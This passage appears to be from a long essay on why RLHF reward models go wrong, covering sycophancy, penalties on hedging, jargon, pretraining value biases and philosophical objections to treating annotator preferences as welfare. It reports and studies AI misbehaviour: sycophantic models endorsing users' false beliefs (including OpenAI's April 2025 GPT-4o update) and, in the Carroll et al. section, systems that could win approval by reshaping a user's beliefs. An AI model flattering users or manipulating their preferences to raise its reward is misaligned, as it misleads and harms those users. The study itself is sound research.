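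Real scores vary within each group, and the result of strong training depends mostly on the highest ones. Suppose instead that every correction scores 1, while 95% of endorsements score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, score 3. Corrections have the higher average, and at β = 1 the share of endorsements falls from 30% to 24%. But at β = 2 it rises to 55%, and nearly all of those endorsements are the charming ones. A developer who compared only average scores, or tested only weak training, would miss this increase.

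### How annotators create the gap

If annotators' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the developer has unlimited labels, the average gap between the scores for an endorsement and a correction equals the average log odds that annotators choose the endorsement. A gap of 0.5 means they choose it 62% of the time. With that gap, the chatbot in the Great Wall example gives the endorsement in 76% of its answers at β = 4 and 98% at β = 10.

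Annotators can have this bias without taking sides in a debate. They may prefer answers that agree with the user, whether the user supports a tax or opposes it. Collecting prompts from users on both sides therefore wouldn't remove the bias.

Agreement may seem kinder, even to an annotator who doesn't share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Annotators may also share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if this is a major cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, but they didn't test this.

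They measured the gap in public reward models using factual questions with added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer or a challenge to the chatbot's first reply. For each prompt they generated 64 endorsements and 64 corrections. Endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then applied best-of-N selection to responses from a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward model had favoured endorsements and decreased on the others. The language model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it.

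The reward models scored the true answer higher on most prompts, so optimising against them would often make answers more accurate. Because the experiment started from finished reward models, it can't show whether annotators caused the gaps.

### How people rate agreeable advice

Direct evidence shows that people rate sycophantic advice highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum about personal conflicts. The forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

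In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read a response that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not. These are the differences that sycophancy made:

| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
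| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that its responses were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. In the version *Science* published under the same title in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 people and found that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

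In the imagined conflicts, the higher ratings look like a mistake, because the researchers chose cases in which forum users had judged the person to be in the wrong. The real conflicts are harder to assess, since nobody heard the other side. The study also measured what people intended to do about their conflicts, not what they did. Still, a developer who used these ratings as labels would get a reward model that gives higher scores to answers that take the user's side.

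### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which users' ratings probably had this effect. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

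The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had already admitted in its first statement, which users quoted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Changing only the weights of the rewards can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the primary reward scores corrections 0.3 higher than endorsements, and the thumbs reward scores endorsements 0.5 higher than corrections. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, corrections score 0.14 higher overall. With equal weights, endorsements score 0.10 higher. If the base policy endorses a false belief 30% of the time and β = 4, the trained policy endorses it 20% of the time with the first weights and 39% with equal weights.

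The people who give the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings also wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest bias in this case. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that separates the effect of the new reward from that of the other changes.

OpenAI's checks before launch didn't stop the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead based on their response. Asking users whether they like a model is a poor test for sycophancy, because they may like it for being sycophantic.

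### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. They considered every policy that endorses a false belief no more often than the base policy does, and chose the one closest to the ordinary RLHF result in KL divergence. A developer can obtain it by subtracting a fixed penalty λ from the reward of every endorsement:

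$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{\beta r}$ for endorsements and corrections. In the Great Wall example, λ = ¼ ln 7.39 = 0.5, which is exactly the gap. The chatbot then endorses the belief 30% of the time, as it did before training. The penalty doesn't make the chatbot any more truthful than the base policy. But it leaves the relative probabilities of different corrections as RLHF set them, so a preference for clear corrections over confusing ones survives.

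Calculating λ separately for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. It prevents sycophancy from increasing on average, but not on every prompt. With either approach, the developer needs a reliable detector of agreement and has to know that the user's belief is false, or the penalty will also discourage agreement with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues proved their results but did not test the penalty. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

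Separating good agreement from bad is difficult. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions that each model could answer correctly by itself. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured the response that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. The researchers tried to remove this bias by finding the direction in which a model's activations shift when a response agrees with the user, and subtracting it. They couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems.

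### Preferences that annotators don't have

Reward models can also favour traits that people dislike. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studies length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each trait, a language model created 100 pairs of responses that differed, as far as possible, only in that trait. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models trained on the same public dataset.

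On average, the reward models contradicted the majority on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was only 12.6% for pairs about lists, but more than half for pairs about jargon or vagueness. Some of these conflicts may be noise, because the panels were so small. The paper's formula also counts a pair as a preference for the original whenever the altered response lacks a majority, so a tie can count as a conflict.

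The reward models tended to favour responses with more of these traits, while people slightly disliked them. On average, the amount of a trait in a response had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

The training labels explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. When the researchers isolated the effect of jargon in their own pairs, people liked it less than those labels suggest. Perhaps annotators chose jargon-heavy answers because those answers were better informed, and the reward model learned to reward the jargon instead.

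Counting only which response scores higher makes a weak preference look strong. Suppose a reward model has learned the 54.4% preference for jargon exactly. If two responses differ only in jargon, it scores the jargon version just 0.18 higher, but it does so every time, so best-of-N selection would always pick that version. This effect can't explain why the models favoured traits that people, on the whole, marked down.

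By contrast, the reward models preferred the sycophantic response about as often as people did, although they still contradicted the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. Three general language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o, preferred the sycophantic response about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaced annotators with these judges could therefore make sycophancy worse.

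To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which a language model had rewritten the rejected response to contain one of the traits. Average conflict with the majority fell to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon, and scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. For sycophancy, however, conflict rose to 44.4%. The original reward models had preferred sycophantic responses slightly less often than people did, so penalising the trait moved them further from people's choices. This makes the reward model less accurate at predicting what the majority prefers, though not necessarily worse at identifying good answers.

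### Length and confidence

Attempts to remove a preference for long answers can create a preference for short ones. Fein and colleagues had reward models choose between a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem and a correct one, which was either concise (about 171 words on average) or padded to about 477. An older model usually chose the correct solution when it was padded, but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to discourage a preference for length, made more mistakes when the correct solution was padded, sometimes choosing a concise wrong one instead.

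Reward models also penalise expressions of doubt, and annotators show a mild form of the same bias. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined public datasets used to train an open reward model. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47% of the responses annotators chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Emphatic expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain", were also slightly more common in the rejected responses.

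The reward model's scores were much more extreme. It gave plain openings an average of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings implies that annotators would choose the plain opening 99.7% of the time. Zhou and colleagues scored only openings such as "I think it's", without an answer, so the gap may be smaller for complete responses.

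An ideal reward model would rank an unhedged correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and an unhedged wrong answer. All five models that Fein and colleagues tested tended to rank unhedged wrong answers above hedged ones. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

The bias against hedging was easier to correct than the bias toward agreement. After the researchers subtracted a single direction from the activations, the models gave higher scores to plain answers on questions they got right and to hedged answers on questions they got wrong. The models apparently had some information about their own reliability, but their general bias against hedging had hidden it.

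A chatbot can mislead people without claiming to be certain. Zhou and colleagues asked people whether they would rely on an AI's answer or look it up. Participants chose to rely on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

### Values that come from pretraining

A reward model usually starts out as a language model, and some of its preferences were already there before it was trained on any labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. Among one-word answers to "what is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

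To test this more widely, the researchers used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", or with communion, such as "friends". They had ten reward models score these words as answers to 54 prompts. When the prompt asked for something good, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The researchers found the same difference in the word probabilities of the original language models, before any preference training.

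They also trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Training on around 100,000 comparisons from another dataset largely removed the gap, but a reward model based on Qwen still differed from both after the same number of comparisons. Two models from other developers still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve part of the original language model.

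Few annotators compare responses that differ only in whether they value freedom or friendship. Where the labels don't settle a question, the reward model probably keeps the leanings it started with. Favoring either value isn't a factual error, but when two reward models trained on the same labels favor different ones, the annotators can't have caused the difference.

The policy can then get the same bias twice, from its base model and from the reward model. Suppose a Llama-based reward model has a leftover bias of 0.2 towards "freedom" over "love". At β = 4, this multiplies the odds of "freedom" over "love" by 2.2. If the base policy is also a Llama model, it probably favoured "freedom" already. Most of the evidence concerns single words, although Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in slightly longer responses.

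Fein and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect. Reward models' scores varied with how closely a response matched the style of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

### Inherited, amplified and new errors

A developer can classify these errors by asking people to choose between answers that differ in only one trait, such as length, then comparing their choices with the reward model's scores and the trained policy's answers. An error is inherited if people make it too, amplified if a later stage makes it stronger, and new if people don't make it.

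| Error | What people do | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring agreement | Rate sycophantic advice higher | Training amplifies it where endorsements score higher |
| Penalising doubt | Choose hedged text slightly less often | Reward models can amplify it |
| Favouring jargon | Choose it slightly more often in ordinary data, but like it less in isolation | Reward models turn it into a general preference |
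| Favouring vagueness | Prefer it much less often than reward models do | Largely new in the reward model |
| Preferring short wrong answers to long right ones | Probably don't share this preference | New, after attempts to correct for length |
| Ranking values by model family | Can't explain it, since the labels are the same | New, from pretraining |

Sycophancy fits more than one category. Three of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested were built from different language models with the same training pipeline. They sided with mistaken users in 24%, 31% and 43% of cases. The bias may have come from annotators, but its strength also depends on the underlying language model.

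The remedy depends on the source of the error. More labels can weaken biases from pretraining, and pairs of answers that differ only in jargon can stop a reward model from crediting jargon for an answer's other qualities. A smaller β limits how far training amplifies a gap, but also weakens everything else in the reward. If annotators themselves prefer agreement, the developer has to change what they see or how they judge it, or override their preference with a penalty. For example, annotators could check the facts before they judge.

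## Uninformed, adaptive, hostile and changing preferences

Checking the facts would help an annotator who thinks the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, but it would do little for one who knows the facts and dislikes people like the user, or for one who has stopped expecting anything better than what she gets. Philosophers have collected cases like these for decades as objections to the preference-satisfaction theory of welfare, which holds that X is better for a person than Y if and only if she prefers X to Y.

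The theory is attractive partly because, as Philips points out in *Preference Satisfaction and the Good*, it spares philosophers from ranking truth, beauty and friendship, and gives nobody's taste a privileged place. It also makes satisfaction easy to define. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke uses a definition under which my preference that it rain tomorrow is satisfied if it rains tomorrow, whether or not I enjoy the rain or even find out about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people think that satisfying just any preference makes a life better, though several philosophers defend refined versions of the theory.

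### Evidence instead of definition

Cost-benefit analysts measure welfare by what people are willing to pay for, so the counterexamples threaten their work too. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, concede that welfare is not preference satisfaction. They argue that economists can instead treat preferences as reliable evidence of welfare when people are concerned with their own interests and judge those interests reasonably well. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, sees little reason to satisfy preferences that are poor evidence of welfare.

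In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch breaks this defence into three conditions. A person's choice is evidence of what is good for her if she has true beliefs about the options, can competently judge which would benefit her, and chooses with her own benefit in mind.

Developers can respond in the same way. They only need labels that usually point to the better response, and don't have to believe that pleasing annotators makes anyone's life better. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) calls this the evidence model of annotation and distinguishes it from two others. Under the extension model, annotators apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time for. Under the authority model, annotators have some right to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the public.

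Applying the economists' defence to reward models is an inference, but it makes the counterexamples less damaging. One possible case is enough to refute a definition of welfare, whereas a set of labels can include many bad cases and still be useful, as long as most labels favour the better response.

The errors may be concentrated on certain prompts, though. Suppose 80% of annotators would normally pick the better of two responses, but something leads them to pick the worse one 5% of the time. If all of those errors occur on a tenth of the prompts, these annotators are wrong half the time on those prompts, and the better response gets only 40% of the labels. So the developer needs to know how common each kind of bad preference is and which prompts it affects.

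### Ill-informed desires

Someone who doesn't know that a drink contains arsenic prefers drinking it to leaving it, and it will kill her. This version of Hersch's example is meant as a counterexample to the premise that whatever a person prefers is better for her. Defenders of the theory usually reply that she wants the drink only because she thinks it will refresh her. They say her basic preferences are to be refreshed and to go on living, and the arsenic frustrates both.

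A reward model can't use that reply, because the label records only which glass she picked. Suppose a user asks how to store homemade garlic oil. Response A says it keeps for months in a cupboard. Response B says to refrigerate it and use it within days, because the bacteria that cause botulism can grow in it. If 30% of annotators know about the danger and choose B, while 80% of the others choose A for its convenience, then A gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the labels. The reward model then scores the dangerous answer higher, even though all of these annotators want the user to stay healthy.

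The counterexample carries over only if annotators act on false beliefs that mostly bias their choices in the same direction. Both conditions seem easy to meet on any subject with a popular misconception. An annotator may even be in a worse position than someone choosing for herself, who might learn from the result, because nobody tells the annotator if, for example, the user fell ill.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists misinformed preferences among the reasons why aligning AI with people's observed choices isn't enough. The objection applies just as strongly to annotation, but a developer can measure how much missing information affects the labels. She could tell a random half of the annotators about botulism before they choose. If a much smaller share of that half chooses A, ignorance explains the original labels. If the share is nearly the same, annotators are weighing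 convenience against risk in a way that more facts won't change.

### Adaptive preferences

Aesop's fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to criticise utilitarians who take people's wants as given. According to the preference-satisfaction theory, the fox loses nothing by being denied grapes he no longer wants. The fable is a counterexample to the premise that people form their preferences independently of what they can get. If they don't, their preferences aren't a neutral measure of how good their options are.

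Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from learning. An adaptive preference tends to reverse when the options change, so a fox who stopped wanting grapes because he couldn't reach them would probably want them again if he could. A fox who had eaten the grapes and found them sour would have a reason not to want them, and being able to reach more wouldn't change his mind.

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum made adaptive preferences a political concern. Sen cited a 1944 health survey from Bengal, taken the year after a famine, in which widows reported far less illness than widowers, although widows were generally more deprived. Nussbaum described Jayamma, a labourer at a brick kiln in Kerala. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted them, but Jayamma didn't protest because she thought this was how things were. A government that measured welfare by complaints would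 have found little wrong in either case.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) applies the objection to AI and argues that adaptive preferences are an unreliable guide to what people really want or deserve. That argument concerns the preferences people reveal through their behaviour in general. Whether it also covers paid annotators is a separate question, and the answer given here is inferred from Elster's case.

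Annotators usually compare only responses that current models can produce. This limits their options without distorting their preferences. The fox, by contrast, thinks less of the grapes because he can't reach them. An annotator who sees two mediocre stories picks the better one, and she would pick an excellent story if somebody showed her one. A developer can fix the limited options by adding responses from skilled human writers to the comparisons.

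To be like the fox, she would have to lower her standards because of what she is used to. This could happen to someone who reads thousands of chatbot stories, but pairwise comparison offers some protection. Suppose people rate a response by how far its quality $q$ exceeds their expectation $e$. In a comparison, the expectation cancels:

$$(q_A - e) - (q_B - e) = q_A - q_B.$$

Separate ratings have no such protection. Suppose speakers of a widely used language receive answers of quality 8 and expect 4, while speakers of a language that the model handles badly receive 5 and expect 1. Both groups give the same rating because their answers are 4 points better than they expected, and a developer who compares their satisfaction will conclude that the chatbot serves them equally well. This case resembles Jayamma's much more than an ordinary comparison task does.

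Pairwise comparison doesn't protect against an acquired taste for a particular feature, since that changes $q$ itself. An annotator who has read bullet points all year might come to find paragraphs untidy. Elster's distinction suggests a test in which experienced annotators and newcomers judge the same pairs, some of them written by people, and the experienced group then reads varied human prose for a few weeks. If their taste for bullet points fades, they had adapted to the text they were given, but if it lasts, they may have learned that bullet points are useful. Until somebody runs such a test, adaptive preferences are a weak objection to pairwise labels and a serious one to satisfaction scores.

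### Preferences about other people's lives

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal. He sympathizes and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit knowing. His preference has still been satisfied, so the unrestricted theory implies that the cure made his own life go better. Parfit found that implausible and used the case to challenge the premise that satisfying a preference always benefits the person who has it.

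The objection has almost no force against a reward model, because nobody trains one to benefit annotators. An annotator who wants an unknown user to recover from an illness is in the position Parfit describes, and her label has served its purpose if the user recovers. This too is an inference from Parfit's case, though hardly a controversial one.

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, raised a more difficult problem in the 1970s. He distinguished personal preferences, about what one enjoys or has oneself, from external preferences, about what other people should get. Suppose a town must choose between a theatre and a swimming pool. Forty-five residents want the theatre and 40 want to swim. Another 15 never swim but support the pool because they admire athletes, so the pool wins by 55 to 45. Dworkin objected that the swimmers' wishes were counted twice, once through their own votes and once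 through their admirers' votes. He was challenging the premise that a decision treats people as equals if it gives every preference the same weight.

By Dworkin's definition, annotators have hardly any personal preferences to express, because they usually judge responses meant for someone else. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for health advice. The annotator has to balance medical accuracy, referring the user to an expert and reducing the user's anxiety, all of which are desirable, but the user is the one who will be anxious or see the doctor.

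Whether this is objectionable depends on what her label is for. A doctor who recommends a drug also has a preference about someone else's life, but no one accuses her of voting twice, because her recommendation is evidence about what will help the patient. Labels are also evidence under Coyne's evidence model, but under the authority model they are more like votes, so Dworkin's objection applies. Suppose a user asks how to choose a first motorcycle, and many annotators think nobody should ride one. If the developer asks them which response they prefer, they can choose the one that argues against riding and so outvote the user on a question about the user's own life. Coyne does not raise Dworkin's objection in this form, so applying it to labels is an inference.

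Coyne offers some defence of the authority model. Annotators gain authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. People often accept a majority decision that goes against them, especially if they expect to be in the majority on other questions. Motorcyclists might accept losing on those terms, but a small religious group that loses every vote on how a chatbot discusses its practices probably wouldn't.

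The instructions can lead annotators to take either role. Coyne contrasts questions about what an annotator knows, such as whether an output is true, with questions about whether the system should be able to produce it. For the motorcycle prompt, a developer who wants evidence could ask which response would better help the user choose safely, which annotators who disapprove of motorcycles can answer sincerely.

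An annotator who judges responses for someone else can't meet Hersch's third condition, because she isn't choosing with her own well-being in mind. She also knows less about the user's interests than the user does. But she isn't subject to the user's temptations. Hersch mentions a smoker who knows that smoking is bad for him but continues through weakness of will. As an annotator, the same man could easily prefer the response that helps someone else quit. Philips describes severely depressed people who want only to stay in bed and can't be bothered to treat an illness. Someone in that state might give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that agrees to leave her alone, whereas an annotator reading the conversation would more likely choose the response that gets her to a doctor.

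### Sadistic and prejudiced preferences

In *Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 1995), the political philosopher Robert Goodin compares a starving person getting a better meal with a sadist indulging his sadism. A theory that measures only how much satisfaction each produces can't distinguish them. It counts both, so enough sadists could in principle outweigh a victim. Goodin is attacking the premise that satisfying any preference is worth something. The economist John Harsanyi, who himself wanted to build morality on preferences, refused to count those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice.

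*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* treats hostile preferences as a problem for AI alignment, noting that people sometimes want to hurt others or see them fail. In annotation, the hostile preference could be the annotator's or the user's, and the two cases need to be handled differently.

A hostile annotator is the easier case, at least in theory, because a label chosen to hurt the user is no evidence of what would help the user. The developer can discard it without settling whether a sadist's pleasure has any value. This conclusion is an inference from Hausman and McPherson's position. True sadism is probably rare among people paid to compare chatbot responses, and it would change a ranking only if it were common or aimed at the same prompts.

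Prejudice is more worrying, because a prejudiced annotator may sincerely believe that she is judging quality. Suppose a user writes in a regional dialect and gets two equally good responses, one in the same dialect and the other in standard English. A fifth of annotators think dialect is unprofessional and always reject it. The rest have no preference and split evenly, so standard English gets 20% + 40% = 60% of the labels. If the base policy writes the two equally often, training at β = 5 makes standard English 7.6 times as likely as dialect. A prejudiced fifth of the population can lose an ordinary vote, but here nobody opposes them because everyone else is indifferent, and strong training amplifies their prejudice.

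The developer can't recognise prejudice in a single label. But the comprehension test suggested earlier for familiar wording works here too. If users understand both versions equally well, the 60% isn't evidence that standard English serves them better.

Hostile preferences are harder to handle. Suppose a user asks for a message that will humiliate a former colleague, and annotators correctly judge which draft would do this best. Their labels are excellent evidence of what the user wants, and might even be good evidence of what would benefit him, if revenge would make him feel better. But the annotators weren't asked about the colleague's interests. Treating preferences as evidence can't fix this, because it addresses only how well labels measure one person's welfare, not whose welfare the developer should promote. Asking separate annotators about harm, as Anthropic did with the helpfulness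 and harmlessness labels described earlier, takes the colleague into account, but the developer must then decide how to weigh the user's wishes against the colleague's. Goodin proposes laundering such preferences, which means excluding or correcting them before they count.

### Preferences that change

Parfit also described an injection of an addictive drug. After it, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you always have one available. Each dose satisfies a strong preference, so a theory that counts satisfied preferences implies that your life has improved. The case is an objection to the premise that only the amount of satisfaction matters, regardless of where the preferences came from.

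Zinke extends this to a "preference adjustment machine", which deletes every unsatisfied preference and makes people want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. For example, if the number of fish in the Amazon is even, they will be delighted that it is even. People may also have a second-order preference that nobody interfere with their preferences, but Zinke replies that the machine could change that preference first.

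Changing someone's preferences isn't always wrong, however. In one of Zinke's examples, your teenage daughter Ann is desperate to be a pop star but can't sing. Getting her interested in painting seems kind. A natural rule is to satisfy the preferences people already have, and to change them only when they can't be satisfied. But Zinke doubts that the theory can justify this rule. Any reason for it would appeal to something like Ann's autonomy, and under the theory only the satisfaction of preferences matters.

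The drug and the machine both involve a suspicious kind of interference, but an example in Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* does not. Paul has an artist's values. He can go to art school and become a struggling artist, or go to business school, where he will come to share a banker's values and succeed at banking. He is well informed, reasons carefully, and nobody coerces him. With his present values, he rates the first life at 0.8 and the second at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. But if he became a banker, he would rate his life in banking at 1. His present preferences therefore favor art school, but business school scores higher, 1 to 0.8, if each life is judged by the preferences he would have while living it. Neither more information nor more careful thought would resolve this conflict.

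### Systems that influence their own scores

For changing preferences, the AI literature makes the transfer in detail. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study systems that can alter the preferences people score them by. In their main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob is a sceptic and would hate this, so he scores the first exposure at −100. But exposure turns him into a believer, who scores every later exposure at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the total after $H$ steps is

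$$-100 + 100\,(H-1) = 100\,(H-2),$$

which is positive from the third step onwards. A system that maximises Bob's approval at each moment will therefore convert him, as long as the interaction is long enough.

The developer can choose a different Bob to do the scoring, but each choice has its own fault:

| Whose approval counts | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Convert him, if the interaction lasts at least three steps |
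| Bob at the end | Convert him, even in a single step |
| Bob at the start | Leave a sceptic alone, but keep a believer believing even if he later has doubts |
| Every Bob he could become | Do nothing |

The last row comes from a proposal by Carroll and colleagues. The system may act only if the result is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. That would allow some good influence, such as teaching a skill the person will be glad of either way. In Bob's case, the sceptic and the believer disagree, so the proposal permits no action. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either rewards influence people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

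Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF most resembles the second row, because annotators judge a response after reading it. A response can then win by changing the annotator's mind with flattery, an authoritative tone or a convenient omission. They suggest that this may explain sycophancy.

The comparison with Bob is limited because the developer usually freezes the reward model before training the policy, so there is no person whose preferences the policy could change during training. The policy can only learn to write the kind of text that persuaded annotators earlier. Text that wrongly persuades people is already a problem, but these mistakes concern one response at a time, and most fall under the ill-informed preferences discussed above. Lasting changes in what people want can increase the policy's reward when the same users keep rating the system and the developer keeps retraining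 on their ratings. The example of Bob can't show whether systems trained this way do reshape their users' preferences, which is an empirical question.

Freezing the reward model creates the opposite danger. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developer fits a reward model to a client, Charlie, while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, although he would otherwise have come to question them. Freedman similarly warns that methods with a fixed target may lock in a whole society's current values. Updating the jury of annotators over time is meant to prevent this. But updating also incorporates any changes in preference that the system itself has caused. If a chatbot has turned Bob into a believer, new labels will show that he approves.

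So the developer needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. Many changes have nothing to do with AI. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people's preferences shift with age, hunger and stress, and that choosing something often makes people like it more, mostly when they had no firm preference before. (If so, annotators who label thousands of pairs may be changing some of their own preferences as they work.) The paper proposes that developers regulate how systems influence preferences and aim for changes that people endorse on reflection. That would rule out Parfit's drug if its users regret their addiction. It doesn't obviously help with Paul, who on reflection would endorse either life once he was living it.

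Treating preferences as evidence of welfare also weakens the original objection. If welfare isn't the satisfaction of preferences, then the addict's craving doesn't show that the drug is good for him, and Bob's approval doesn't show that conspiracy theories are good for Bob. Paul's case is still a difficulty, because his two sets of preferences disagree and are equally good evidence by every condition on Hersch's list. Of all the counterexamples, his seems the hardest to answer with better labels. Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare in such cases by a list of goods that people with many different outlooks recognise as valuable, instead of by preferences.

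### Showing that the evidence is reliable

The evidential reply depends on how good the evidence is. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that Hausman and McPherson still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or are at least the best evidence available. A developer must also show this for labels, which is harder because annotators are judging someone else's interests.

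To check whether people's choices are good evidence of their welfare, economists need some independent knowledge of welfare. Hausman, as Hersch reports, suggests relying on platitudes. Almost everybody agrees, without needing a theory of welfare, that illness makes a life worse and enjoyment makes it better. If people choose well where such platitudes apply, economists can trust their choices in similar cases where no platitude applies.

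For a reward model, this would mean testing annotators on prompts where one response is uncontroversially better, such as the one about garlic oil, and extrapolating to the rest. Hersch sets aside whether such extrapolation is justified in general, but in annotation it seems unreliable. Developers need human labels most for prompts where nobody can check the answer, such as advice on whether to leave a job, and an annotator who knows about botulism may have no insight into careers.

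Many developers check annotators against "gold" labels they wrote themselves. Coyne points out that this suits the extension model, in which annotators are supposed to reproduce the developer's judgements. Passing this check shows that the annotators agree with the developer, but both could be wrong about what helps the user. Agreement among annotators is somewhat better evidence when the question has a correct answer, although people who share a misconception will also agree.

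It would be more direct to follow users after the conversation and see who was better off. Hersch objects to Hausman that platitudes support many measures of welfare besides choice, including self-reported life satisfaction and objective measures such as life expectancy. When those measures disagree, the evidential argument gives no reason to follow preferences over the others. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts already show such a disagreement, since people rated the sycophantic advice more highly but became less willing to repair the relationship.

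A developer can judge whether the labels in the garlic oil example were reliable without choosing a particular measure of what is good for the user, because botulism is bad by any sensible measure. To judge the labels in the quarrel between friends, she first has to decide how much it matters that the user feels vindicated and how much it matters that the friends make up.

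## Idealised preferences: what people would want under better conditions

Telling annotators about botulism corrects one mistake on one prompt. Philosophers and economists have proposed a much more general correction, which is to count what people would prefer under better conditions, such as having all the facts and reasoning well. A reward model fitted to these idealised preferences would avoid errors caused by ignorance and haste, and the developer wouldn't have to find each error separately. But nobody can observe such preferences directly, and the proposals differ on what the better conditions are.

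### Five proposals

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt argued that a desire is rational if it would survive after the person had pictured the relevant information vividly, repeatedly and at suitable moments, without pressure from anyone else. Someone who fears all dogs because one bit her in childhood might lose the fear after enough vivid reminders that most dogs are friendly.

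Harsanyi distinguished manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences are those a person's behaviour shows, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He wanted each person's own preferences to remain the final standard, so a choice could be bad for someone only if it conflicted with what they wanted at a deeper level. True preferences can still be malicious, so he excluded sadism and envy separately.

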